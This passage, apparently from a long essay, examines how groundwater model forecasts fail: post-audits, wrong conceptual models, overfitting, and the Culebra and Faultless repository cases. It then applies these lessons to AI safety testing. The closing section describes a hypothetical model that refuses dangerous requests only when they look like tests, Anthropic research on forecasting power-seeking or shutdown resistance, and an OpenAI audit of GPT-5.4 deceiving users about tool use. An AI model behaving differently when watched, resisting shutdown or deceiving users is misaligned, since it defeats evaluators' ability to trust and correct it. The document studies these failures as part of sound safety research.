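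Whether wrong conceptual models or wrong inputs caused the errors also matters to the 1992 dispute. De Marsily claimed only that tests could check a model's geometry and parameters. If bad pumping forecasts caused most of the errors, the post-audits are weak evidence against him, because pumping depends on what farmers plant, which no test of a model can predict. The post-audits are stronger evidence against him if the conceptual models were wrong, since those models had passed the kind of check he relied on.

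### What the auditors blamed

The table sorts ten of the post-audits by the cause the auditors gave. Some appear twice because the auditors explained two errors separately. An asterisk means the auditors did not report rerunning the original model with the actual inputs.

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Wrong inputs | Central Arizona, average error\*; clean-up site with added wells, in part\* |
| Wrong parameter values | Blue River, storage; Coachella, water levels; military facility\* |
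| Wrong or incomplete conceptual model | Blue River, missing sources of water; Coachella, salt; Florida wellfield; Sundre\*; Naturita, unconfirmed\*; central Arizona, scatter, suspected\* |
| Unrepresentative calibration period | Arkansas River\* (rerun of a revised model only) |
| Several causes, not separated | Idaho plume\* |

The conceptual model has the most entries, but this is weak evidence because most of these explanations were proposed after the error was known. In seven of the ten cases, nobody reported rerunning the model with the actual inputs, which would separate input errors from model errors. Even in Arizona, the clearest case of input error, the cause is not certain. Konikow showed that the error in total pumping was large enough to explain the average prediction error, but a model error could have partly offset it, as happened in Nebraska. Only rerunning the Arizona model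 with the actual pumping can rule this out.

In the other three cases, wrong inputs did not fully explain the errors. According to the USGS, correcting them would have made the Blue River forecast worse. With corrected inputs, the Coachella model still predicted far too large a rise in water levels near the ponds. The Florida model did improve, but its main fault was the assumption that water levels would soon stabilize.

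Three cases cannot establish a general rule, especially since auditors may be more likely to rerun a model they already suspect, and a similar rerun at Uley South turned out well. The three reruns do show that faults in the early models, as well as bad pumping forecasts, caused errors.

### Where an input ends and the model begins

Auditors also have to decide what counts as an input. *Hydrogeological conceptual model building and testing* (Enemark, Peeters and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 59 studies that compared alternative conceptual models of groundwater, and found that the usual division into model structure, parameters and inputs is poorly defined in this field. Its own scheme counts rainfall and pumping rates as part of the conceptual model, which includes what enters and leaves the aquifer.

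Within that account, they distinguish quantities set outside the aquifer from those that depend on the aquifer. Rainfall doesn't depend on the head, but the exchange of water with a river does. An auditor can therefore work on the rule that the model should calculate any quantity that would have been different if the heads had been different. At Ravnik in Croatia, infiltration probably rose because pumping had lowered the head. An auditor who entered the higher infiltration as an "actual input" would excuse the model for missing a process it should have included.

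The distinction between a parameter and a concept is no clearer. The storage coefficient near the Coachella ponds was a number, but the auditors had to change it because the water had risen into dry sediment. Enemark and colleagues adopt a definition from Suzuki and others, under which uncertainty is conceptual if a modeller needs a different model to represent it and cannot just vary a number. Replacing a no-flow boundary with one that lets water through is a conceptual change, while altering the head at a boundary that already lets water through is not. By this test, a storage coefficient that is too low is a parameter error, but a model that cannot change its storage as the water rises has a conceptual error.

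Sometimes the true input is unknown. *Anthropogenic influences on groundwater in the vicinity of a long-lived radioactive waste repository* (2017) examines unplanned pumping from the Culebra Dolomite, the water-bearing layer above the New Mexico waste site. The modellers used a model calibrated on 2007 water levels and nine planned pumping tests to search for the pumping rate that best reproduced the later drawdown. They did this with both an average model and 100 variants of it.

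Fitting the pumping rate to the observed drawdown is a sensible way to estimate an unknown rate, but it cannot also test the model, because the fitted rate compensates for the model's errors. Suppose that the head at the strip aquifer's boundary has fallen by 0.75 m and nobody has metered the wells. The fitted extraction is 0.075 m³/day per metre of width if the transmissivity is 500 m²/day, and 0.15 if it is 1,000 m²/day. Both models reproduce the drawdown exactly, so an auditor who treated either model's fitted rate as the actual pumping would find no error in that model.

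### Bredehoeft's surprise rate

A modeller chooses the conceptual model before the calculations begin. Bredehoeft (2003), in *From Models to Performance Assessment*, warned that calibration is a poor check on this choice because a wrong or incomplete conceptual model can often be calibrated adequately.

In *The conceptualization model problem* (2005), Bredehoeft used the term "surprise" for new data that overturn a conceptual model, and likened it to a paradigm shift. He wrote that "limited empirical data" indicated that surprises occur in 20 to 30 per cent of model analyses. Clifford Voss, the editor who introduced the journal issue containing the paper, put the figure at roughly 25 per cent in *The future of hydrogeology* (2005).

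Other hydrogeologists often cite this work, but the abstract doesn't say how many analyses Bredehoeft examined or how he chose them. If, for illustration, he had found 7 surprises in 28 analyses, the 95 per cent interval for the underlying rate would run from about 13 to 43 per cent. Even 25 surprises in 100 analyses would leave a range of about 18 to 34 per cent. These intervals are also valid only if the analyses are a random sample, and hydrogeologists are more likely to remember and publish cases in which new data overturned the conceptual model.

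Bredehoeft cites audits of all five early forecasts described above. If he counted those cases, his rate and the table of causes rest partly on the same evidence, so agreement between them means less.

The rate may also understate how often conceptual models are wrong, because a wrong model produces a surprise only if someone collects the data that expose it. *Ranking Competing geologic interpretations via foundation-model-assisted generative hydrologic inversion* (Rashid and O'Malley, 2026) describes a 2007 experiment in which Bond and colleagues avoided this problem by using an invented geology. They collected 412 interpretations of one synthetic seismic section, an image of buried rock layers like those geologists make using sound waves. Only 21 per cent identified the intended structure. With a sample of this size, the uncertainty interval is about 17 to 25 per cent, but it applies only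 to that one image. Groundwater modellers also have measured heads and flows to work with, so the figure does not carry over to them directly. It does suggest that experts can settle on a wrong concept far more often than later data reveal the error.

Neither figure shows what caused the errors, because a wrong conceptual model can still give a good forecast. Imagine 100 forecasts, 25 of which come from conceptual models that new data later overturn. If all 25 miss badly and only 10 of the other 75 do, wrong concepts account for 25 of the 35 bad misses. But if 10 of the 25 miss badly and 30 of the other 75 do, the proportion is 40 per cent in both groups, and the surprises have made no difference to accuracy. The surprise rate is 25 per cent in both examples. Bredehoeft thought that surprises add an uncertainty many people overlook, but he did not conclude that they make models unusable.

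### Choosing a concept or testing several

Bredehoeft saw no ready remedy, but he advised hydrogeologists to collect as much data as feasible, using complementary methods, and to remain open to a dramatic change in the conceptual model. He thought the choice of conceptual model was ultimately subjective.

Shlomo Neuman, a hydrologist at the University of Arizona, discussed the 2003 article with its author in a short published exchange under the same title, *From Models to Performance Assessment* (Neuman and Bredehoeft, 2004). Neuman had already proposed a more systematic treatment of the problem in a report for the NRC, *A Comprehensive Strategy of Hydrogeologic Modeling and Uncertainty Analysis for Nuclear Facilities and Sites* (Neuman and Wierenga, 2003). The report describes a procedure that runs from the first conceptual model to the uncertainty of the final prediction. According to Enemark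 and colleagues, Neuman and Wierenga advised modellers to keep building alternative models until they can find no other plausible explanation of the site.

A modeller who follows Neuman and Wierenga forecasts with several conceptual models, so the water manager can see how far the predictions differ. If the modeller instead makes one subjective choice, the manager can see only the uncertainty within that choice. In the strip, forecasting with both the rock boundary and the flow divide would give drawdowns of 2 m and 1 m respectively, and the manager would know that someone should investigate the boundary before the wells are installed.

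The stopping rule is also the weak point of Neuman and Wierenga's approach, because a modeller who finds no further explanation may simply have run out of ideas. Enemark and colleagues describe the ideal as a set of mutually exclusive concepts that together cover every possibility, but they cite several hydrogeologists who consider complete coverage impossible in practice. Enemark and colleagues still think modellers who use several concepts are less likely to rely on an invalid one or to understate the uncertainty.

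*A review of conceptual model uncertainty in groundwater research* (2022) points out that geologists have been urged to use multiple working hypotheses for more than a century, yet groundwater modellers rarely define and test even one. One reason may be that, as Enemark and colleagues note, changing a single agreed concept often means rebuilding the whole numerical model. Other modellers deal with conceptual doubt by choosing whichever concept produces the largest impact. This can reassure a regulator that the forecast does not understate the harm, but it works only if the modeller knows which assumption is the cautious one, as the Florida modellers thought they did.

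### Whether a closer fit gives a better forecast

A good fit to past data is not a reliable sign of a good forecast, so modellers still have to worry about choosing the wrong concept. The link between fit and forecast is difficult to check at a real site because nobody knows exactly what the aquifer is like. In 1988 the American hydrologist David Freyberg used an invented aquifer instead, in a classroom exercise. Graduate students calibrated models of it by trial and error and then forecast the heads in pumping wells after a change to a river. How well a student's model matched the original data had no relation to how well it forecast.

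The students knew many of the aquifer's properties, which real modellers seldom do. Their poor forecasts therefore cannot easily be blamed on a missing aquifer or a misplaced body of rock. Choosing the wrong parameter values was enough to cause the errors.

Hunt, Fienen and White (2020), in *Revisiting “An Exercise in Groundwater Model Calibration and Prediction” after 30 years*, rebuilt Freyberg's aquifer and calibrated models of it with modern software. When they used only heads, many sets of parameters fit the data, as in the strip. Once they added a flow measurement, modern methods overcame all the problems Freyberg had noted.

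Hunt and colleagues obtained the best forecasts from a model with many parameters. They estimated conductivity at scattered locations called pilot points and used "soft knowledge", meaning general expectations about the site, to keep the values reasonable. But the model that fitted the data best did not forecast best. They blamed overfitting, in which calibration adjusts a flexible model's parameters to match errors and quirks in the measurements that will not recur in the forecast.

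They also checked the uncertainty ranges. A model that treated the aquifer as a single uniform zone had only three of its six forecasts inside the calculated ranges, while the model with many parameters had all six. The second result is encouraging, but six forecasts from one aquifer are too few to confirm that the ranges are reliable.

*Editor's message: Groundwater modeling fantasies* (2011) describes an extreme case of overfitting. A doctoral student drew a circle around nearly every well in a regional aquifer and gave each circle its own parameter values, which he adjusted until the model reproduced all his data. The editor doubted that the values were real or the model useful. With roughly one adjustable region per measurement, the student could have matched the data equally well with almost any account of the geology, so the match was not evidence that his account was right.

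Carrera and Pool made a comparison closer to ordinary practice, using the coastal aquifer at Mar del Plata, Argentina, where hydrogeologists have nearly a century of data. They represented how transmissivity varies across the aquifer in two ways. One divided the aquifer into zones that followed the geology. The other used geostatistics, which fills in the values between measurements according to a statistical description of how they vary. Both fitted the calibration data about equally well, but the geological models made "much better predictions".

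The two maps of transmissivity looked alike only where measurements were dense. Elsewhere the geostatistical method had few measurements to use, while the geological models could incorporate geologists' knowledge of the rock. Carrera and Pool also found that the randomly generated versions of the aquifer stayed too close to the most likely one, so their spread understated the uncertainty of the predictions. They suggested that traditional validation and peer review might assess uncertainty better than purely statistical methods.

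Carrera and Pool were objecting to statistical models that ignore geological understanding. Hunt and colleagues' most flexible model gave the best forecasts, but soft knowledge constrained it, so the two positions do not necessarily conflict. In both studies the better forecasts came from models that used information beyond the heads. Each study covers a single aquifer, and the Mar del Plata abstract does not give the size of the improvement. The studies show that two models with similar fits can differ greatly in forecast accuracy, but not how often this happens.

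Whether Mar del Plata counts as a conceptual error depends on the definition. Carrera and Pool treat it as one, but Enemark and colleagues found that hydrogeologists disagree about whether a different pattern of conductivity is a new concept or just a new set of parameters. Anyone surveying the causes of errors would therefore have to define these terms first, or two auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same cases.

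### Ranking two accounts of the Culebra

The conceptual model of the Culebra underwent a documented change that counts as a surprise by Bredehoeft's definition. According to Rashid and O'Malley, the 1996 licence application for the New Mexico repository treated the layer as fully confined and isolated from the surface. The modellers expected its heads to look steady while the repository operated, but monitoring showed that the heads were rising and that they responded to major rainstorms. Under the revised concept, the rocks above the Culebra do not seal it at Nash Draw, an area west of the site. Rain there raises the head, and the change spreads east.

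Rashid and O'Malley used the case to test a way of scoring written descriptions of geology against measured heads. For each description, they had ChatGPT's image generator draw many maps of high and low conductivity. They trained one neural network on the patterns in the maps and used a second to find the pattern that best fit the measured heads. A flow model then calculated the heads that this pattern would produce. The description with the smallest error between calculated and measured heads ranked first.

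The Culebra comparison used 32 heads measured in 2000, which span only about 28 m. The typical error was about 3.8 m for the revised concept and 4.3 m for the original (7.598 and 8.595 times an assumed measurement error of 0.5 m). The difference between the two concepts is about as large as the assumed error of one measurement, and both models miss by far more than measurement error can explain.

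The revised concept ranked first in all 100 runs of the comparison. However, 99 of those runs used the same 32 heads with random noise added, so they show that small changes in the heads do not reverse the ranking, but not that new data would confirm it. Rashid and O'Malley used the heads both to choose each pattern and to score it. They also set the heads along three of the model's boundaries by fitting a plane to the same measurements. They withheld no measurements, although they acknowledge that only withheld measurements would test prediction.

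A more basic problem is that the calculation left out the main difference between the two concepts. The revision was about rain reaching the aquifer and heads changing over time, but the flow model had no recharge and calculated only a steady state. The instructions for the images differed chiefly in that the revised version asked for branching channels connecting the zone of high conductivity to the moderate one. Both versions asked for low conductivity in the east, although very low transmissivity there was a feature of the revised concept. The scores therefore compare two patterns of channels and provide almost no evidence about whether the Culebra is sealed off from the rain.

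Rashid and O'Malley tested the ranking method on 595 cases with invented geology, each with 250 measured heads. It ranked a precise description of the true geology above a vaguer but broadly correct one in 58.5 per cent of cases, and above a wrong one in 82.5 per cent. The order was right when averaged over all the cases, but a real site provides only one case. If the method is equally reliable whichever of two similar descriptions is true, a success rate of 58.5 per cent means that a single ranking shifts even odds to only about 1.4 to 1 in favour of the higher-ranked description.

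A ranking, like an uncertainty range, covers only the candidates someone has supplied, so Rashid and O'Malley advise readers to consider the size of the remaining error as well as the order. The 3.8 m error here suggests that neither version is close to the truth, or that the images, the networks or the flow model introduced errors.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

Auditors could settle much of the question about inputs by rerunning old forecasts with the pumping that actually occurred. They would choose the forecasts by date or region, before anyone looked at how they turned out, and each would need its original model files and a record of actual pumping. They would rerun even the models whose forecasts looked accurate, since two errors may have cancelled. If between a quarter and a half of the large misses remain after the rerun, estimating that share to within 10 percentage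 points would take 70 to 100 large misses from separate sites. Only three of the ten cases in the table qualify at present.

The auditor needs a further test to divide the remaining error between parameters and concepts. The test is to keep the old concept, refit its parameters to the new measurements and check whether the result conflicts with any other measurements. In the strip, suppose the wells show 1 m of drawdown instead of the predicted 2 m. The auditor can correct the prediction by doubling the transmissivity, but must then also double the recharge to match the old heads. If a river gauge had already ruled out the higher recharge, and the gauge is right, the concept must be wrong.

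A model that passes such a check has still been adjusted after the event. Voss complained that once hydrogeologists have reformulated a failed model to fit the new data, they again have nothing to check it against. They can, however, check it against measurements collected later, as Reichard and Meadows proposed for their revised Coachella model. A revised concept that correctly predicts what happens when the pumping or recharge changes again has much better support than one that only explains the last failure.

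Before a new wellfield opens, modellers can record a forecast from each rival conceptual model and work out where the forecasts differ most. Enemark and colleagues found that modellers still struggle to obtain data that both distinguish between conceptual models and bear on the model's purpose. Only 33 of the 59 studies they reviewed stated that purpose in the introduction. For the strip, someone would have to start gauging the river before pumping starts.

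## Whether a test over years can support a prediction over millennia

A forecast recorded before a new wellfield opens can be tested within a decade or two, but a forecast for a waste repository can't. The longest post-audit described so far covered about 22 years, while American waste regulators were concerned with 10,000 to 100,000 years, a period at least 450 times as long. The confidence de Marsily drew from a successful test may not extend to the distant future if the test measured the wrong quantity, the model's errors grow with time, or the record is too short to include rare events.

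### Measurements that do not reveal the travel time

People who live near a repository need to know how soon contaminated water could reach them. Darcy's law gives the flux, or flow through each square metre of aquifer. The water itself moves faster than this figure suggests, because solid rock takes up most of each square metre. Its average velocity is

velocity = flux / effective porosity

where the effective porosity is the share of the aquifer's volume through which water actually moves.

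If the strip aquifer is 50 m thick, the flux next to the river is 0.02 m/day. At that constant flux, water takes about 55 years to travel 2,000 m if the effective porosity is 0.2. If the effective porosity is 0.01, as it may be in rock where water moves only through cracks, it takes less than three years.

Steady heads do not depend on the effective porosity, so both values give the same head in every well, and even a century of steady measurements would not help to choose between them. Heads that change over time are a little more informative in a shallow aquifer, where pores drain as the water table falls and the storage coefficient gives some indication of the pore space. In a deep confined aquifer, changes in head reveal very little about the pore space.

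A tracer test, in which researchers add a detectable substance to the water and time its arrival, measures the velocity more directly. Malama, Kuhlman and James (2018), in *Core-scale solute transport model selection using Monte Carlo analysis*, reanalysed tests on a 51-cm-long core of the Culebra Dolomite from New Mexico. Pores made up 14 per cent of the core's volume, but in the models they fitted to the tracer data, the pores that carried the flow made up only 4.5 to 6.9 per cent on average, depending on the model. A calculation using the total porosity would have given a travel time two to three times as long.

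### Errors that grow after the test ends

Some errors stop growing, as the low-flow model's error in drawdown does once the heads have settled, but an error in velocity makes the error in a plume's predicted position grow every year. If water moves at 0.1 m/day and the modeller's figure is 10 per cent too low, the predicted front of the plume is 37 m behind the real one after ten years, which a few monitoring wells could easily miss, and 3.7 km behind after 1,000 years.

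In that example the error remains 10 per cent of the distance travelled. A fault in the model's structure can also make the percentage error grow, and Malama and colleagues looked for this in the Culebra core. They compared three models:

- The single-porosity model assumes that all the water carrying the tracer moves.
- The double-porosity model adds pores in which the water stands still and exchanges tracer with the moving water at a single rate.
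- The multirate model allows many exchange rates, because the rock contains pores of many types and sizes.

They calibrated each model and then produced 500 sets of parameters that still fitted the measurements reasonably well. At 4.1 days, the 500 versions of the double-porosity model were right on average. By 4.7 days, they tended to overestimate the concentration of tracer leaving the core. The single-porosity versions increasingly underestimated it, while the multirate versions stayed close to the measurements.

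The calibration used data from the whole test, so the study measured a growing misfit rather than a failed forecast. The study also compared moments only 14 hours apart in one test on one core, so it cannot show how quickly such errors grow in an aquifer. The models' behaviour after the last measurement gives a better idea of what a short test might miss. The late concentration falls as t^(−3/2) in the double-porosity model and as t^(−5/2) in the multirate model, where t is time, so the ratio of the two predictions grows in proportion to time. If two such models agreed on day 5 and the pattern continued, they would differ by a factor of 10 on day 50 and 100 on day 500.

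The failed uranium forecast at Naturita may be a case of this kind, if slow release was the cause.

### Events too rare for a short record

An earthquake could open a new path for the water, or an extreme flood could raise the water table, even if nothing of the sort has happened since measurements began. Suppose that such events occur independently, at a constant average rate of λ a year. The probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate:

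λ = ln(20) / T, or about 3/T

With no events in 20 years, the bound is 0.15 a year, so the record cannot rule out a rate as high as one event every six or seven years. An event that happens once in 500 years on average has only a 4 per cent chance of appearing in a 20-year record, but it would be expected to happen about 20 times in 10,000 years.

Geologists can extend the record by studying old sediments and faults. If the deposits would have preserved signs of such an event and show none for 100,000 years, the bound falls to 0.00003 a year. That still allows a 26 per cent chance of at least one event in the next 10,000 years. To bring the chance below 5 per cent, the empty record would have to cover nearly 600,000 years. Observing many similar sites also helps. Watching 100 sites for 20 years is equivalent to watching one site for 2,000 years, if all the sites share the same rate and events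 at one are independent of events at another. Neither kind of evidence helps much if the rate changes, for example because the climate shifts or people begin drilling.

Nordstrom writes that volcanologists can use gas, tremors and heat to judge whether an eruption is imminent, but that it would be very difficult to predict when and how often Etna will erupt over the next thousand years. He considers it much safer to prepare for a large earthquake than to rely on predicting one. Repository designers can do the same by choosing barriers that would withstand such an event whenever it came.

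### Old water, old ore and claims that need only a bound

Defenders of long-term models can reply that some evidence is already thousands of years old. Groundwater contains radiocarbon, half of which decays every 5,730 years, so hydrogeologists can estimate how long ago the water left the surface. They can date younger water with shorter-lived substances such as tritium. If water at one well is about 55 years older than water 2,000 m upstream, an effective porosity of 0.01 is hard to defend in the example above. But the age depends on the ratio of porosity to flux, so the modeller still needs a separate estimate of the flux.

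*Reevaluation of Constraints on Groundwater Flow Using Geochemical and Isotopic Data* (2007), an appendix to a report on the Yucca Mountain flow model, applies this kind of evidence. It uses the chemistry and isotopes of water from wells near the site to study where and how fast groundwater flows and how water from different sources mixes. The aim was to check the flow model without relying on purely hydraulic arguments.

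A groundwater sample can have an old radiocarbon age even if some of its water arrived recently. Suppose nine-tenths of the water in a sample is 10,000 years old and one-tenth has only just arrived, with equal amounts of carbon per litre. The sample's radiocarbon age would be about 8,300 years. A regulator might find that age reassuring, even though the recent water shows that a contaminant could arrive quickly. Testing the sample for tritium could reveal the young water.

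Natural analogues cover even longer periods. Nordstrom took part in discussions of one such project, at the Alligator Rivers uranium deposits in northern Australia, and recalls that participants at the 1994 Denver meeting considered analogue studies valuable for building confidence. But geologists can study only the deposits that still exist. An ore body that has survived for a million years shows that uranium can stay in place that long under some conditions, but not how many other deposits dissolved.

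A regulator may also need only a limit. A modeller can show that water will take at least 10,000 years to travel 2,000 m by showing that its velocity stays below 0.2 m a year, without calculating an arrival date. Sometimes no groundwater model is necessary. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so less than 0.4 per cent of it remains after a century, wherever the water goes. This argument is of little use for plutonium-239, because about three quarters of it remains after 10,000 years.

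According to Nordstrom, the Denver participants accepted that for some models such bounding calculations are the best anyone can do. A bound is safer than a best estimate only if the modeller has not overlooked a faster route or, as in Florida, a slower process.

### Testing a thousand-year model with three wells

In January 1968 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission carried out Faultless, an underground nuclear test of between 200 kilotons and one megaton in central Nevada. Modellers later predicted how far groundwater would carry the contamination over the next 1,000 years. Conditions in such a basin change so slowly that modellers have little history to compare with a model's results. In 2003 and 2004, Ahmed Hassan of the Desert Research Institute therefore proposed a way to test the measurable parts of the model. Hassan, Chapman and colleagues (2006) applied it and reported the results in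 *Validation Analysis of the Groundwater Flow and Transport Model*.

The model consisted of 500 versions, each with a different arrangement of rock and conductivity. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Use the model to decide what to measure and where to drill.
2. Drill the wells and collect as many kinds of data as possible.
3. Score each version against the old data used for calibration.
4. Test each version against the new data, and check whether contamination has travelled farther than any version predicts.
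5. Combine the scores and discard the versions that do badly on most tests, which narrows the range of predictions.
6. Decide whether enough versions remain. If not, work out whether the input values were skewed, in which case new versions may help, or whether the conceptual model is wrong.
7. Ask the site's owner and the regulator whether the results are good enough. If they are not, revise the model and test it again.
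8. Once they are satisfied, design a long-term monitoring programme.

None of this tests the 1,000-year prediction. A good result strengthens the case for the assumptions behind the prediction and leaves fewer versions of it to consider. A bad result can expose a wrong assumption centuries before the 1,000 years are up, as happened at Faultless.

The state of Nevada approved the plan in December 2004, before drilling began. The three new wells, each more than 1,100 m deep, provided nine measurements of head, four of conductivity, six vertical head gradients and the rock type in 60 of the model's cells. Under the plan, the model would pass if more than 40 per cent of its versions scored above a reference value, but only about 1 per cent did. It could still have passed if more than half of the 19 numerical measurements had fallen within the middle 95 per cent of the model's predictions, but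 only 18 per cent did. This second requirement was lenient, since about 95 per cent of the measurements would fall within that range if the model's ranges were accurate.

At the depth of the explosion, the measured heads were 117 to 158 m higher than those in a simplified model that left out the explosion's effects. The heads also implied that water there flowed in almost the opposite direction to the original model's prediction. The modellers had assumed that the pressure from the explosion would soon fade, but it had apparently persisted for nearly 40 years. Hassan and colleagues wrote that this basic assumption "was proved wrong" and that the wells had clearly not validated the model.

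A rough new model, in which faults trapped the pressure, came within 17 to 45 m of the heads at that depth, though the modellers had adjusted it to fit them. Based on this model, the pressure might take hundreds of years to disappear. If so, this error would shrink with time, unlike the errors in the Culebra core.

After the formal test failed, Hassan and colleagues concluded from a broader review that the new data still supported the main prediction, that contamination would not travel far in 1,000 years. Part of their evidence was that the wells contained no tritium above the natural background. This is weak support, because many other models would also have predicted none there. In addition, about seven-eighths of the tritium from 1968 had decayed by then.

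The rock found in the wells is better evidence. The wells passed through less of the hard volcanic rock that the modellers had expected to carry the fastest flow, and its conductivity was much lower than in the model. Both errors had made the original prediction more cautious.

However, the wells supplied no data on effective porosity or on how much the rock slows contaminants, and the unexpected heads could make water move faster. The model used an average conductivity of 0.00085 m/day for its least permeable rock. With that conductivity and a head gradient of 0.1, close to the gradient between two wells in the shallower sediment, water would travel about 310 m in 1,000 years if the effective porosity were 0.1 and 3.1 km if it were 0.01. This calculation exaggerates the danger, since the gradient would fall as the pressure faded and barriers may be keeping it so steep. Still, low conductivity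 alone does not establish the 1,000-year claim. A tracer test at the site would provide more useful evidence than another set of head measurements.

### Predicting a process and predicting a date

Nordstrom thinks part of the dispute comes from confusing two meanings of "prediction". A phenomenological prediction uses scientific principles and stated assumptions to work out what will happen under given conditions. For example, a chemist can predict that sodium dropped into water will react violently and, knowing the mass and the reaction rate, can calculate how long the reaction will take. A chronological prediction foretells the future, such as when somebody will next drop sodium into water, which the chemist can't calculate.

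The two kinds of prediction coincide for the planets, because their orbits are regular, a few simple laws govern them and astronomers have made many measurements. They differ for groundwater, because a modeller can calculate how an aquifer will respond to a given amount of pumping and recharge but cannot foresee the pumping and climate of the distant future. Nordstrom reports a common rule that a groundwater forecast should extend no further ahead than the length of the record used for history matching. Even that may be too long, since the Coachella model failed within 12 years despite 32 years of calibration data.

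Nordstrom goes further and sees "nothing scientific" about modelling a repository for 10,000 years or more, because nobody can test the result in time for the decision. This is too strong if it rules out every calculation about the distant future. He accepts astronomers' predictions as accurate, though nobody can wait 10,000 years to check the position of a planet either. The two cases differ in how completely the tested laws and measurements cover everything that could affect the outcome.

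Scientists working on Yucca Mountain answered that they could test the component models separately. Nordstrom replied that those tests are also short, and that the components interact in ways that do not appear when each is studied alone. Faultless supports his second point. Measurements of rock type and conductivity did not show that pressure from the explosion was still controlling the flow, which became clear only from the heads in the new wells.

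### Which long-term claims the evidence can support

A regulator can therefore accept some statements about the distant future and should reject others, even when they come from the same model.

| Claim | Best available support | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 per cent of the tritium will remain after 100 years | The measured rate of radioactive decay | Secure |
| Under present conditions, water will take more than 10,000 years to reach the river | Flux, effective porosity and water ages that agree and leave a wide margin | Defensible, unless a fast route has escaped notice |
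| No large earthquake will disturb the site in 10,000 years | A much longer geological record | Defensible only as a probability |
| Contamination will reach the river in about 4,000 years, at a stated concentration | A calibrated model and assumptions about future climate and pumping | Not defensible as a forecast |
| Nobody will drill into the site in 10,000 years | None, because past drilling rates need not continue | Not defensible |

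The second claim matters most for a repository, and how much trust it deserves depends on its margin. If the calculated travel time is 12,000 years, a modest error in porosity is enough to make the claim false. If it is a million years, the calculated velocity would have to be too low by a factor of 100. A single overlooked fracture zone could cause an error that large, and Bredehoeft's surprise rate is a reason to keep looking for one. Modellers can do this now with boreholes, tracers and water ages, without waiting for the contamination to arrive.

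## What the record implies for long-term claims about AI systems

In 1994 Oreskes and colleagues wrote that nobody can verify models of open natural systems, and that "no doubt the same may be said" of many artificial intelligence models. They gave no example. In a note, they observed that programmers were also arguing over the word "verification", partly because people wanted assurance about software on which public safety depends, such as missile guidance.

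AI developers now face a similar demand. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain training runs of their most advanced models, and described full safety cases as an aspiration. A developer who argues from tests that a system will behave acceptably later is making a prediction, and the groundwater record gives some idea of how such predictions fail.

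### What corresponds to the groundwater model

A groundwater model represents an aquifer. A language model, the kind of AI system that writes ChatGPT's answers, corresponds to the aquifer, because its behaviour is what people want to predict. The groundwater model corresponds to whatever the developer uses to predict later behaviour from test results, such as a set of test questions, a statistical extrapolation or an assumption about what the system can reach.

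Nonuniqueness also arises in testing AI systems. Suppose one language model refuses every request for dangerous chemistry, while another refuses only when the request reads like a test question. Both pass a test of a thousand such questions and differ only in real use, just as the low-flow and high-flow models of the strip aquifer gave the same heads until the wells started pumping. Another thousand test questions would not distinguish the two language models, but a sample of real conversations might.

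Unlike hydrogeologists, AI developers have the whole system they are studying. They can copy its weights, the numbers set by training, and ask it the same question thousands of times from the same starting point, whereas hydrogeologists cannot return an aquifer to an earlier state. Developers also see outcomes much sooner, because a popular system handles more requests in a day than any auditor could read.

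De Marsily based much of his defence on mass balance, but no comparable law connects a language model's behaviour in one setting with its behaviour in another. Estimates of that behaviour therefore resemble the fitted black boxes that he criticised.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

A developer may test a language model on a thousand queries before users send it billions. If none of the thousand produces a harmful answer, the rare-event bound still allows a failure rate of about three per thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to learn more from a small test. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models they studied.

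Because a language model chooses its words partly at random, a query that usually produces a refusal may occasionally produce a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call the probability of such an answer the query's elicitation probability, p. They can estimate p even when every answer they have seen was safe, and then study how the largest values of p grow with the number of queries. They convert each p into a score,

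score = −ln(−ln p)

and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line gives the forecast.

Suppose the most dangerous 1 query in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁴ and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻³. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the trend is extrapolated along a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 2.25 and then to 1.69. The worst of 100,000 queries would then have a p of about 2 per cent, about 20 times the worst value expected among the first thousand.

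Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Over a wider range of settings the figure was 72 per cent, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that. The method underestimated the danger in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are the worse error because they give the developer false confidence.

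Jones and colleagues also tested whether instructions that adapt a model to a particular job, such as health assistant, might lead it to seek power or resist being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 where no instruction in the small test had produced a probability above 0.5. The questions were multiple-choice, and the researchers warned that a model's answers might not reflect its behaviour in open-ended work.

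In all these experiments, the small test and the simulated deployment used queries from the same source. This design corresponds to Klemeš's split-sample test, the easiest of his four. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the type of query changes, although they expected attackers to adapt and people to find new uses for the models. Their largest simulated deployment was about a thousand times the size of the test, still much smaller than real use. The method addresses scale, but a developer still needs other evidence about how a system behaves in unfamiliar conditions.

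### A post-audit of GPT-5.4

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI predicted how often the company's model GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, from producing sexual content to deceiving users about its use of tools. To make these predictions, they took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies. After the release, they graded real conversations with GPT-5.4 the same way and compared the results with their predictions.

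They froze the predictions before looking at the outcomes reserved for the comparison. But the predictions reflected a change made to the method after GPT-5.4's release, so they were not quite forecasts recorded before the event.

Across 60 comparisons from three releases, the predicted and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster could do well on this measure just by knowing which kinds of misbehaviour are common, because some are much more common than others. Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is a harder test. Among the cases in which a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and OpenAI's older tests also allowed a prediction, the new method got the direction right in 12 of 13, while the older tests, which used prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 right.

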